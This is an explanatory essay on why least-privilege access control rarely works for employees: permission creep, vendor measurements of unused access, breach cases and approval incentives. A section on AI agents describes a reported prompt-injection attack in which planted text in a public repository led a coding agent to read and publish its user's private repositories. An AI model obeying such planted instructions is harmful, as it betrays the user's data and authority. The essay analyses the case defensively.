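# Why least privilege has failed for human employees, and whether AI agents change the reasons

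## What does least privilege ask for?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a person or program should have only the access its work requires. Under the rule, a hospital receptionist who books appointments can open the calendar but not the test results, and a program that prints invoices can read the billing records but not change them. Security writers call anyone or anything that can hold access a *principal*, whether it is a person, a program or an AI agent. Organisations have endorsed the rule for some fifty years but rarely achieve it, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026).

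Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard wording of least privilege in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is the sixth of eight design principles they set out for computers that many people share. Nobody at the time knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so they offered the principles to make flaws fewer and less serious.

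The word "job" in the principle is best read as a piece of work rather than a post, since it is something to be completed. On that reading, the ideal was always access per task. Multics, the MIT time-sharing system behind the principle, supports this reading. Saltzer (1974) had stated a nearly identical rule a year earlier in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, though only for programs and "privileged" users. Multics users had to choose a project at the start of every session, and the system opened or refused files based on both the person and the project. If a file's entry named Jones on the Inventory project, Jones could open it only while working on Inventory. A project might last for months, so access matched the work only coarsely, but it did change with the activity.

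Later definitions are inconsistent about whether permissions should match a single task or a whole job. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal agencies, and the *least privilege* entry in its glossary includes one definition that refers to "assigned tasks" and another that refers to what an entity needs "to perform its function". A function includes every task that might come up in a job, so it requires at least as many permissions as any one of those tasks, and usually many more. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, a NIST bulletin from 1995, takes the wider reading, in which an organization identifies what the job involves, determines the minimum permissions for it, and limits the employee to those. Even this is often difficult or costly, according to the bulletin.

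Least privilege is meant to limit damage. Saltzer and Schroeder put accidents and errors first. An employee who lacks permission to delete the customer database cannot delete it by accident. Deliberate misuse by insiders was an equally early concern. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) gave the original motive for such controls as keeping one user's "malice or error" from harming the others. NIST's catalogue of security controls adds outsiders who have taken over an account. An intruder with a stolen password can do whatever the account's owner can do, so limiting the owner's permissions also limits the intruder. A smaller benefit is that investigators have fewer programs to examine after a misuse if fewer programs could have caused it.

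Sometimes an organisation withholds a permission so that the right person makes a decision. In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder, an airline lets its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list. A police officer who wants the list must ask a manager with the authority to consider the request.

Least privilege does not prevent people from misusing access that their work requires. For example, an employee whose job is to pay invoices can pay a false one.

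### Permissions, the access matrix and roles

A permission, or entitlement, is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a database. Parkinson and colleagues write it as an operation-resource pair. The resource can be defined broadly or narrowly. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) allows for permissions as broad as access to an entire section of a network and as narrow as access to one field of one record.

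Lampson arranged all the permissions in a system as a table, the access matrix. In its usual modern form each row is a principal, each column is a resource, and each cell lists the operations that the principal may perform on the resource. (Lampson's own rows were "domains", the contexts in which programs run.) For a small payments office the matrix might look like this:

| | Invoices | Supplier records | Payments | Ledger | Archive |
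|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments clerk | read, correct | read, edit, export | create, cancel, refund | read | read |
| Payments manager | read | read | approve | read | – |
| Overnight payment program | – | read | read, send | write | – |

Least privilege asks that no cell contain an operation beyond what the principal's work requires.

Real matrices are enormous and mostly empty, so no system stores one in full. Lampson described two ways to save space. A system can keep each row with its principal, as a list of what that principal may reach, or keep each column with its resource, as a list of who may reach it. The second kind of list, called an access control list, makes it easy to find out who can open a given file but laborious to find out what a given person can open. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of Unix, where anyone can quickly look up the members of a user group, but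 finding everything the group can reach generally means searching the entire file system. Saltzer reported the reverse problem on an older MIT system, which kept some of its access records in users' own directories, so an auditor had to search all the directories to learn who could reach one file. An employer that wants to check whether an employee's access matches their work needs the whole row, and will often have to assemble it from many separate systems.

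Filling in the matrix cell by cell is slow, because a firm with 1,000 employees and 500 resources has half a million cells. Most organisations therefore use role-based access control, which grants access through roles. A role is a named bundle of permissions for everyone with a certain job. The administrator decides once what a payments clerk may do, then assigns each new clerk to that role. Sandhu and colleagues argued that this suits organisations because their activities change less often than the people who carry them out.

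Their model also supported access per task. An employee with several roles opens a session and activates only the roles the task requires, leaving the powerful ones off until needed. In the basic version, though, the employee alone decides which roles to activate, and nothing stops someone from activating all of them every morning. Sandhu and colleagues said that roles can support least privilege but cannot enforce it, because a security officer can put too many permissions into a role. A role that serves everyone in a job also tends to include permissions that only some of them need. Narrower roles would fit better, but there would have to be more of them, which eventually leads to role explosion, where there are so many roles that they are as hard to manage as individual permissions.

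### From hiring to departure

An employee's access should change as their job does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the usual way of managing this, in *Introduction to identity and access management*, as a "joiners, leavers and movers process". A joiner receives an account and the permissions for the post. A mover, someone who transfers or is promoted, should gain the permissions of the new post and lose those that only the old one required. A leaver should lose all access. *Access control*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, similarly advises adjusting access when staff change role and removing it promptly when they leave.

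NIST asks organisations to notify whoever manages the accounts when a user leaves, transfers or no longer needs certain information. It leaves each organisation to set the deadline for this notice. If organisations grant new permissions without removing old ones, permissions build up over time, which is called permission creep.

The standard remedy for creep is the access review, a periodic check in which managers or system owners confirm or withdraw each person's permissions. NIST includes this review among its least-privilege controls because the need for a permission may change as the organisation does. Here too, NIST leaves each organisation to set the frequency.

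Nearly all the access described so far is standing access, which employees have even when they aren't using it. The alternative is just-in-time access, where an employee requests a permission, receives it for a limited time, and loses it automatically. Many people have used a small version of this on their own computers. Unix's "sudo" command and the User Account Control prompt in Windows let a user apply administrator rights temporarily to do one privileged task. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives both as examples of least privilege.

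### Excess privilege: the payments clerk

Call the set of permissions that a principal holds *H*, and the set that its work requires *N*. Excess privilege is what remains when the second is taken from the first:

*E* = *H* − *N*

Each permission in *E* is an over-grant, which the principal has but does not need. An under-grant is a permission in *N* − *H*, which the work requires but the principal lacks. Strict least privilege requires *H* = *N*, with neither error.

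The payments clerk in the table holds ten permissions. To pay an invoice, she reads it, reads the supplier's record for the bank details, and creates the payment. That takes three permissions, so her excess during this task is seven. Over a year she also corrects some invoices, cancels some payments and looks things up in the ledger, so she uses six. Measured against the year, her excess is four, because she never edits a supplier's record, exports the supplier list, issues a refund or opens the archive.

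Both figures are right, but they measure excess access over different periods. An organisation must choose a period before it can report how much excess access it has, and the longer the period, the smaller the excess. An employer that removed the four unused permissions would satisfy the wider definition, access for the post, but the clerk would still handle each invoice with twice as many permissions as needed to pay it.

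Use is also an imperfect guide to need. If no supplier was due a refund this year but one will be next year, the refund permission belongs in *N* even though no log records its use. The clerk might also use a permission without needing it, for example by browsing the ledger out of curiosity.

Now the clerk becomes payments manager. Her new job requires four permissions. She can already read invoices, supplier records and the ledger, but she also needs to approve payments. The company adds the approval permission and removes nothing, so she now holds eleven permissions, seven of them excess.

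The number of permissions a person holds matters less than their combination. Many organisations practise separation of duties, so that no one person can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a cheque that an accounting clerk and an account manager must issue together. This is the usual protection against misuse of access that the work does require, and the promotion has undone it. Each of the new manager's permissions was reasonable when she received it, but together they let her, or anyone who steals her password, change a supplier's bank details, create a payment to the new account and approve it.

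Suppose instead that the company had forgotten to add the approval permission. She would have found out with the first payment in her queue and asked for it that morning. People don't complain like this when they have too much access. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same asymmetry in the design of security mechanisms, where a mistake that wrongly refuses access is noticed quickly, whereas one that wrongly allows it "may go unnoticed in normal use". They concluded that a system should refuse by default and allow only what someone has given a reason for. Under this rule a new employee starts with no permissions, but the rule doesn't get a permission removed once the reason for it has gone.

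### AI agents as holders of permissions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling software tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model receives a description of the available tools, which may search a mailbox, query a database or run a program, and produces a structured request to use one. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The idea that an autonomous agent might hold permissions is older than language models. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues noted that their "user" could be an intelligent autonomous agent such as a robot, but they limited the term to human beings for simplicity.

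An agent can get access in several ways. It may use a person's login, which lets it do whatever that person can do. It may have its own account, with permissions that an administrator has chosen, as a new employee would. Or it may carry a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A token can represent the user's access or the agent's own, and the issuer can restrict it to certain operations on certain resources.

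Parkinson and colleagues work through a case on GitHub, a service where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. A user connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older, broad type of token. This gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The rest of the agent's access is excess privilege for the length of the task, like the clerk's other seven permissions.

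Prompt injection makes the excess dangerous. An attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack, which required no password, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, untrusted text had borrowed the user's authority. Checking the agent's identity does not prevent this, because the request comes from the right agent with a valid token. The check does not establish whether the user authorised that particular action.

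Parkinson and colleagues say that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next request might be to fix a program that will not build, which means changing code, and the one after that might concern another repository. A token that covers all three tasks grants more access than any one of them needs. The alternative is task-scoped permissions, which are chosen for one task and withdrawn when it ends. The 1975 wording requires this if "the job" is read literally. A person or program must then decide what each task needs before the agent begins it.

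## How much of their access do employees use?

Excess privilege is hard to measure because no system lists the permissions each person's work requires. Systems do log what people did, so most researchers compare the permissions people hold with the ones they used over some period, and treat the unused ones as a sign of excess. On this measure, employees use very little of their access.

The most recent large measurement of employees' access is Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (March 2026). Oso and Cyera analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, or about 1,500 per worker. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions. Oso sells software for controlling permissions and Cyera sells data security software, so both profit if employers worry about the result.

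This count defines a permission as one kind of action on one type of resource. Oso explains that someone who can read 500 sales records and opens only one has fully used the permission to read sales records. The 96% figure therefore doesn't count the other 499 records as unused access. Oso measured access to individual records separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

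Much of the unused access belongs to people who never open the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes the other 96 as holding working logins for a system they never open. The few who did use an application used 17% of their permissions in it. (Since 17% of 4% is less than 1%, the overall figure of 4% of permissions used must come from a different average, perhaps one that gives more weight to a few busy applications.) An employer could close the inactive accounts, but it would have to work out which permissions each active user can do without.

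The sample consists of companies that already buy tools to manage access or protect data. Oso argues in its press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), that the average employer is "almost certainly worse". That may be right, but a company might also buy such a tool because its permissions were unusually bad. Some of the 2.4 million may not be people, since an earlier version of the report calls them "end users" and defines users to include software services and AI agents.

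### Earlier measurements and who made them

Several other sellers had already published similar figures when Oso and Cyera presented their work as the first measurement of its kind. In data from more than 150 organisations, Microsoft (2021) found that over 90% of identities, meaning accounts for people or software, used less than 5% of their permissions. It updated the figures in its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. StrongDM's *The Broken Promise of Least Privilege* (2023) covered access to databases, servers and other infrastructure. In December 2025 Veza, which sells identity security software, counted dormant accounts.

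| Seller | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers | Permissions unused over 90 days | 96% |
| Veza, 2025 | Millions of identities at large companies | Dormant accounts | 38% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million cloud identities | Permissions unused | 98% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Permissions unused | 99% |
| StrongDM, 2023 | 225 companies | Privileged credentials unused over 90 days | 85% |
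| StrongDM, 2023 | 225 companies | Users who had not used their access over 90 days | 29% |

These percentages measure different things, and Microsoft's are the least informative about employees because only 34.5 million of the 209 million identities in its 2024 report were human. The rest were workload identities, which are accounts for programs. Microsoft found that programs used 3% of their permissions and that people used slightly less.

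Microsoft's percentages also depend on how many permissions exist. More than half of the identities were "super" identities, with access to every permission and every resource. Microsoft counted about 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms in its 2023 report and 51,000 a year later. An administrator who holds all of them and uses 400 would go from using 1% to 0.8%, even though the administrator's work and the damage they could do haven't changed much.

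A percentage also doesn't show which permissions are dangerous, since the right to rename a report counts the same as the right to erase a customer database. Some of Oso and Cyera's other results are more useful for judging danger. They found that 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data. In Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, most organisations gave administrator rights to about 5% of users, but several gave them to nearly 30%.

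The best-known figure from outside the industry comes from *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 field study by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, supported by US government grants. The researchers visited several banks and spent three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. People told them of cases in which 50–90% of those with access to a particular data store also had old access to information they no longer needed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not count this themselves and the cases were probably chosen because they were striking.

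Surveys are less direct evidence than logs. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* covers a poll of 1,000 technology and security chiefs conducted for CloudEagle, another seller of access software. According to the poll, half of employees have excessive privileges, and 48% of the executives admitted that former staff still had access. Executives can know whether former staff still have access, but they can only guess what share of current staff has too much.

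Sellers publish most of this research because their products collect access logs from many companies at once. Universities rarely get such data, and employers have little reason to publish their own. Sellers also tend to hope for a particular result. Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, wrote in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* about betting colleagues beforehand that users had far more access than they used. For years, Neray had wanted a figure that would show customers how much they needed to tighten access. Microsoft ended its 2023 report by inviting readers to try its permissions product.

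The sellers' commercial interest is more likely to affect which number they put in the headline than to make the numbers false. Oso could have led with the 83% of permissions that active users left unused, but it chose the larger figure, which includes everyone who never logged in. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with a different definition because the logs are private. The sellers' agreement is good evidence that most permissions go unused in any given quarter, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

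### Unused or unneeded?

Cyera concludes from the 96% that employers can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". Some engineers build tools on a similar idea. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by researchers at Amazon, assumes that a policy should allow no more than an application has used over an observed period, such as 90 days. In the payments clerk example, this treats the permissions she used as if they were *N*, the permissions her work requires.

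Whether that is safe depends on how often needs arise. Suppose the clerk needs a certain permission once every two years on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that she does not need it in a given 90 days is

e^(−90/730) ≈ 0.88

If all her permissions were like this one, about 88% would look unused in any 90-day window, although she needed every one of them. The same formula gives the share that would look unused for other rates of need:

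| Average time between needs | Unused over 90 days | Unused over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | almost none |
| 3 months | 37% | 2% |
| 1 year | 78% | 37% |
| 2 years | 88% | 61% |
| 6 years | 96% | 85% |

Running the formula backwards gives a rough test of the 2026 figures. Rare need could explain the whole 96% only if the average permission were needed once in six years. That is implausible for access people hold for their daily work, so a large part of the 96% is probably real excess. But rare need could explain all of the 83% among active users if each permission were needed about once every sixteen months, which is plausible for tasks such as correcting last year's accounts or covering for a colleague on leave.

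Employees use some permissions every day, never use others, and need many only at certain times of year. A log that runs from February to April will miss a task that comes up every December. A longer log would catch more, but to catch 95% of the permissions that are needed once every two years on average, an employer would have to keep logging for six years, and by then many of the staff would have different jobs.

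Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, studied 16 months of logs from 38 people at a software company that used Amazon's cloud. The company let its staff do anything there, so permissions did not limit which operations they used. Users active in the first month performed an average of 66 different operations that month, and those active in the last month performed 63. Over the full 16 months, the average was 168. A permission set based on one month's use would have left out more than half of the operations a typical user performed over the full period.

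The comparison is rough, because only 17 of the 38 were active in the first month and some of the later operations may reflect new duties. But people who joined late or left early also lower the 168, so the gap may be wider for someone who stayed throughout. Sanders and Yue left software accounts out of the study because their behaviour was so regular that a log was enough to set their permissions accurately. The human users varied enormously, from each other and over time. This difference is another reason not to apply Microsoft's figures, which are mostly about software, to employees.

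Sanders and Yue also generated policies from past logs and scored them against what people did next. Policies based on longer logs refused fewer of the operations people later attempted, but allowed more that they never performed. The scoring counted every permission unused in the test period as excess, so it also could not distinguish rarely needed permissions from unneeded ones.

With programs, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the code. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's cloud and worked out from the source code which permissions each one could ever use. This analysis covers even operations that run once a decade, so the result doesn't depend on a time window. On average, the applications held 419 permissions and needed 1.55. In one task-list application, five functions shared the same six permissions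 although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

The average is misleading here too, because only 48% of the applications had any excess and the extreme cases came from wildcards, which are entries that grant every operation on a service. A single wildcard for Amazon's file storage grants 106 operations. Still, this is much firmer evidence of unneeded access than any log of employees' behaviour, because it compares permissions with source code, which describes the work completely. No employer has a similarly complete list of what a payments clerk might have to do.

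Employers could narrow the gap with data they already have, such as which permissions other people in the same job use. If 50 clerks each need the refund permission once every two years, the chance that none of them uses it in 90 days is about 0.2%. So if nobody in the group uses a permission for a quarter, the job probably doesn't require it. The job sometimes requires it if two or three people use it, but the employer may not need all 50 to hold it.

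An employer could test this more directly by removing half of the unused permissions at random, making them easy to request, and counting over the next two years how many people ask for them and how much work is delayed. The employer would also need to record the reason for each use, since people sometimes use permissions they don't need.

One of the banks in Sinclair and colleagues' study asked employees to give up access they did not need and then had managers check the rest. Employees gave up 15% of their applications voluntarily, and by the end most people's permissions had fallen by 30–50%. But many were left without access their work required, some because they had not recognised a permission from its description and others because they had given up one application without knowing that another depended on it.

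The bank's experience suggests that employees are poor judges of their own needs, and that cutting access by even a third can go too far. It does not refute Cyera, because the bank relied on people's judgement instead of logs. A rare need may not justify standing access if someone can grant the permission quickly when needed.

### Does excess access cause harm?

The best-documented case is Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos until September 2017. An engineer working on outdoor floodlights could watch recordings from customers' bedrooms. Between June and August 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, picking out cameras with names such as "Master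 Bedroom".

Ring's systems did not detect him. A colleague reported him, and her supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring then restricted its customer service agents, but hundreds of other staff and contractors kept full access, and in January 2018 a second employee used his to spy on a female colleague. The following month Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. A year later it began requiring the customer's consent in most cases.

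These are the regulator's allegations, and Ring settled the case. EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023), from a privacy campaign group, puts the payment at $5.8 million. In response to the settlement, Ring said it has strong controls on which employees can see stored videos. If the complaint is accurate, excess access made the spying possible, because the first employee could not have searched for bedrooms if Ring had limited him to the recordings his work involved.

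The usage measurements described earlier would have missed this case. The employee's permission to view videos would have counted as used because he watched them for an hour or more on many days, and under Oso's definition a single viewing would have been enough. His access was excessive because of whose videos he could open, yet a log of his activity would have shown that access as heavily used.

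Excess access also helps outsiders. After attackers took over Twitter accounts in July 2020, Menn, Paul and Satter (2020) reported in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*, citing two former employees, that over a thousand employees and contractors had been able to use internal tools that could change an account's settings and hand control to someone else. Some of them presumably needed the tools to help customers, so the figure doesn't show how many people had excess access.

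The number of employees with access to the tools is also the number of people an attacker could try to trick or bribe. Suppose a thousand employees have access, and each has a one in a thousand chance of falling for an attack, independently of the others. An attacker who tries all of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If only a hundred have access, the chance is just under 10%. An employee who never opens the tools adds as much to this risk as one who uses them daily.

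Such cases show that excess access can do serious harm, but not how often. Verizon, the telecoms company, classifies thousands of confirmed data breaches every year, including those in which people abuse access they were legitimately given, which it calls privilege misuse. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), privilege misuse made up 3% of breaches, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. The data cover more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), so 3% is still several hundred. Insiders of every kind, including careless ones, played a part in 12% of breaches. In the 2024 edition, errors accounted for 73% of insider breaches, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

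The 3% is a poor estimate of the harm from excess access and could be too high or too low. It includes people who abused access they needed for their work, which least privilege does not prevent. But it leaves out outsiders who steal an employee's login and gain access to far more than the employee ever used. Verizon classifies most such attacks as system intrusion, which made up 61% of breaches, but the category does not show how much further the intruders got because of excess permissions. The 3% also leaves out misuse that nobody discovered. The FTC concluded that Ring had no idea how many times its staff had improperly watched customers, since it learned of the known incidents only because people happened to report them.

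Neray, whose company sells a remedy for unused access, thinks employers had some reason to tolerate it. Neray says that employees work slowly, use judgement and fear for their jobs, so a person who can access a hundred things and uses seventeen "isn't really a problem". Neray argues that the problem is worth spending money on now because companies have begun giving the same access to AI agents.

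## Why do employees keep getting more access than they need?

Employees accumulate access they don't need through ordinary events such as hiring, promotion and covering for a colleague, because adding permissions takes less effort than working out which ones someone needs. Managers seldom intend the excess. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who interviewed or observed the people involved, in banks, universities, hospitals and a multinational company. *Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013) called current practice "dysfunctional at best" after two such studies with 52 participants at four companies.

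### How permissions build up

New employees often start with a copy of someone else's permissions. The large investment banks that Sinclair and colleagues studied had thousands of systems and millions of permissions, so new employees had great difficulty getting the right ones. A common solution was to request a copy of whatever the "most well-endowed person in the department" had. This makes sense to the newcomer because someone who already does a similar job evidently has enough access to do it, while a list drawn up from scratch will probably leave something out.

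Copying an employee's access also gives other people permissions they don't need. In the payments office, the promoted clerk has eleven permissions, although a payments manager needs only four. If the company hires a second manager and copies her access, he will be able to edit supplier records and create payments, even though he never worked as a clerk. When she leaves, the company may copy his access for her replacement. By then the seven extra permissions are in effect part of the job, and nobody in the office remembers why managers have them.

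Employees also keep old permissions when they change jobs. IT staff joked to Sinclair and colleagues that they could trace a person's career from their permissions. Sometimes there is a good reason to keep old access. The researchers describe an accounts clerk who, after a promotion, keeps the ability to write cheques so that he can help at busy times. If his new job also lets him edit or delete the records of those cheques, he can steal money and hide the theft. His colleagues see the benefit of his help but are less likely to notice the dangerous combination of permissions.

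A transfer of this kind preceded one of the largest trading losses in banking history. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the French bank Société Générale reported a loss of $7.2 billion in 2008 after an employee moved from monitoring trades to making them. The bank had not removed the access from his old job, and he used it along with what he had learned there about the bank's controls. Removing the access would have left him with the knowledge, so excess privilege explains only part of the loss.

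In many organisations, it is unclear who should remove old access. Sinclair and colleagues found that bank employees often reported to several managers, each responsible for a different project and aware of only part of the employee's work. People regularly had to ask who should approve a request. When no manager was clearly responsible, the IT department tended to grant whatever people asked for, and then had no way to tell when they no longer needed it.

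Even where one manager is clearly in charge, someone else usually changes the settings. Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at five organisations and found that this split caused much of the trouble. The people who decided who should have access usually could not see who had it, and the administrators who could see the settings often did not know when to change them. Six interviewees described staff changes that nobody had told them about. One was annoyed that departments gave a leaver's account to the replacement, which passes on all the leaver's permissions and may leave two people knowing the password. Another used the file system to look up who owned a folder and could approve access to it, and fairly often found that the owner had left the university.

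Eight of the eleven interviews were with people who managed doors and keys rather than files, and none of the organisations was a for-profit company. But the problem is probably at least as large in a large company, because more people stand between the manager who knows about a transfer and the administrator who can act on it.

Removing access works better when an office already records the event that should trigger it. One university in the study had linked its swipe-card system to the registrar's records, so people who left lost their access automatically. Another organisation gave temporary staff an end date when they joined, which also worked well, although managers occasionally forgot to report a change of plan and somebody lost access too soon.

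No office keeps a record of when an employee stops covering for a colleague or finishes helping with a project. Unless somebody sets an end date at the start, access for this temporary work stays in place until someone happens to notice it. One administrator disliked making exceptions to the normal rules partly because they were hard to remember later.

Unneeded access can accumulate even when administrators are careful. Suppose that each time an employee changes jobs, 20 of her permissions become unnecessary and the company removes 80% of them, leaving four. If the company never goes back to remove the ones it missed, she will have 20 unneeded permissions after five moves, and the number will keep rising with each move.

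### Slow requests and quick approvals

A slow procedure for getting access can also leave employees with more access than they need. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied how 118 employees of a European multinational dealt with its access rules, and 75 of them described problems with access. The full results are in Bartsch's doctoral thesis (2012), *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*. The participants had volunteered through the company newsletter for a gift voucher, and people with grievances may have been more likely to take part. The results are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how common they are.

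Interviewees complained 15 times about the effort of requesting a change and 14 times about the wait, which could last months according to one of them. Others did not know whom to ask. Someone who needed a file that day would often borrow a colleague's password while the request went through. Interviewees mentioned ways around the rules 58 times, including 21 mentions of sharing passwords and 12 of sending documents by other means, such as email.

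An employee who borrows a colleague's password can do everything the colleague can, and the logs record it all under the colleague's name. Refusing or delaying one permission can therefore create far more excess access than granting it would, and that excess won't appear in any count of the permissions people hold. *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (Sinclair and Smith, 2008) reports similar stories from other industries. In one, the head of information security at a large US corporation spent the first part of each day working around policies that his own group had introduced.

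Waiting also gives people a reason to hold on to access, and to ask for more than they need the first time. An employee who waited three weeks for a permission will not want to give it up if she might have to wait another three weeks to get it back.

People who approved access requests often had little basis for their decisions. Bartsch counted 17 mentions of approvals that nobody had thought through. One interviewee described people bringing forms to be signed because somebody had told them they needed the access. In one group, the job of approving requests had gone to whoever was best with computers. Some approvers had no written policy to follow, and one recalled a colleague who took a refusal personally. Approvers seldom have to explain why they granted access, but without a policy to cite, they have to defend a refusal alone.

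Making approval faster did not solve this. The company had two systems for sharing documents. To open a shared folder, an employee filled in a form, which went to the line manager and then to whoever was responsible for the folder. This was slow, so people worked around it. On SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, the employee clicked a link that emailed someone in the team that ran the site. This was quicker, but the people making the decisions might know little about security. Interviewees made 59 comments about problems linked to the shared-folder procedure and 9 about problems linked to the decisions, compared with 29 and 23 for SharePoint.

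### Can anyone decide needs in advance?

Better procedures would help only if someone could say what each employee will need. Sinclair and Smith point out that security researchers often assume an organisation has a correct set of permissions that stays correct as jobs change. The professionals they spoke to repeatedly said this was untrue. Many projects to introduce access controls begin by gathering managers, users and technical staff to write down everything each job requires. One senior security specialist found this idea ludicrous. He said the staff did not have the time and could not have captured all the nuances of the work even if they had.

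Any such list also has to stay accurate long enough to be useful. Sinclair and colleagues learned of a 3,000-person business group at one investment bank whose structure changed 1,000 times in a few months. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks. If a bank spent a year listing its employees' needs, the list would be out of date by the time it was finished.

Organisations usually rely on supervisors to know what access their staff need. A supervisor may understand the work well without knowing which permissions it requires. Even the people who do the work can get this wrong, like the bank employees who gave up access and then found they could not do their jobs.

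Hospitals are a good place to test whether anyone can predict what access staff will need, because many of them record when the prediction fails. Most electronic record systems have an emergency override, often called "breaking the glass", which lets staff open a patient's record without the usual authorisation. If ordinary permissions matched the work, staff would rarely use it. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital system that made extensive use of overrides and found that staff used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions.

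A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures from Norway that probably come from the same study. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of the system's users had done so. A record counts towards that half after a single override, even if many other people opened it without one during a hospital stay, so the share of all record openings that involved an override could be much lower. The 45% is stronger evidence that overriding the rules was a normal part of the job for a large share of the staff.

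The hospital could not tell how many of these overrides were necessary. Staff had to give a reason, but they often chose one from a ready-made list or wrote something uninformative, and Rostad and Edsberg judged the log too large to check for misuse. Some overrides may have been made out of curiosity or for convenience.

The more informative reasons suggested that the hospital could have met some needs through ordinary access. For example, if a laboratory has to override the rules every time a certain kind of sample arrives, the need is predictable and the hospital has failed to provide for it. Other needs are harder to foresee. Rostad's later thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), describes care as often unpredictable and argues that access should follow the process of treating a patient as it changes. The logs are therefore strong evidence that the hospital predicted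 needs badly, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done better.

### What a refusal costs, and who pays

A manager may approve access while knowing that the employee probably won't need it. A simple model illustrates why. Let *p* be the chance that the employee needs the permission in a given year, and *D* the cost if she needs it and does not have it. Let *q* be the chance that someone misuses the permission in that year, and *L* the resulting loss. The organisation should grant the permission when

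*p* × *D* > *q* × *L*

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that she will need it, and that being without it would cost four hours of work at $80 an hour. Then *D* is $320, and refusing costs $32 a year on average. Suppose also that the chance of misuse is one in 100,000 and the loss would be $10 million. Granting then costs $100 a year on average, so the firm should refuse. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

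The manager who makes the decision faces different costs:

| | Average yearly cost of refusing | Average yearly cost of granting |
|---|---|---|
| The firm as a whole | $32 | $100 |
| The manager | $32 | close to $0 |

Refusing a permission delays the manager's own team, while the firm would bear any loss from granting it, so the manager will grant it and is not being careless. Refusal would be worthwhile for the manager only if the firm made them bear about a third of any loss, which is more than $3 million. No employer could collect that much from a manager, and the most it can usually do is dismiss them.

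The manager won't discover the mistake through experience either. Refusing 1,000 permissions like this one would cause about 100 delays a year, and the manager would hear about most of them. Granting them all would create about a 1% chance of an incident each year, so the manager would have roughly a three in four chance of getting through a 30-year career without one. Yet granting them all would cost the firm an average of $100,000 a year, compared with $32,000 for refusing.

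The firm's case for refusal also depends on the chance of misuse, which nobody knows. If it were one in 500,000, granting access would have an expected cost of only $20 a year, and the firm should grant it. No company could use its own records to distinguish that probability from the earlier one. But it can easily count the hours its staff spend waiting for access, so people arguing about a particular permission tend to weigh a known number of lost hours against a guess about the risk.

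The model understates some risks because it covers only one permission at a time. An approver who sees only the latest request may correctly judge the risk of that permission alone and still give the employee a harmful combination of permissions, like the promoted clerk's.

### When is it right to grant too much?

In an emergency, too little access can do more harm than too much, the reverse of what least privilege usually assumes. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that they let every clinician see every patient's data, because working out who needed what was too complex and a wrong refusal could kill a patient. Anyone in the control room of a power grid could do anything, since there might be no time to log in during a crisis. An oil refinery required a password to enter its control room, so staff wrote it on the door in case someone had to shut things off in a fire.

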